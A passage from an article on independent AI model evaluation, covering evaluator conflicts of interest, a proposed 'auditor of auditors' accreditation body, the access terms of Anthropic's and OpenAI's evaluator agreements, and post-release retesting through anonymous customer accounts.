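The problem of developers choosing their own evaluators is harder to fix by technical means. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme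 and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, modelled on the body that oversees company accountants in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give evaluators a reason to resist pressure from the companies that host them.

That body doesn't exist yet, so the terms of each agreement matter most for now. Anthropic's terms for METR address the objection better than OpenAI's terms for Apollo because they give METR broader access. But both agreements are voluntary, and either company could give its next evaluator less access.

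After a model's release, evaluators can also repeat some of their tests through an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know about, which is inexpensive and needs no one's permission. The results won't match exactly, because the public model will have safeguards that the test version lacked. But if those safeguards couldn't explain a large difference, evaluators would have good reason to ask whether the developer had shown them the right model.
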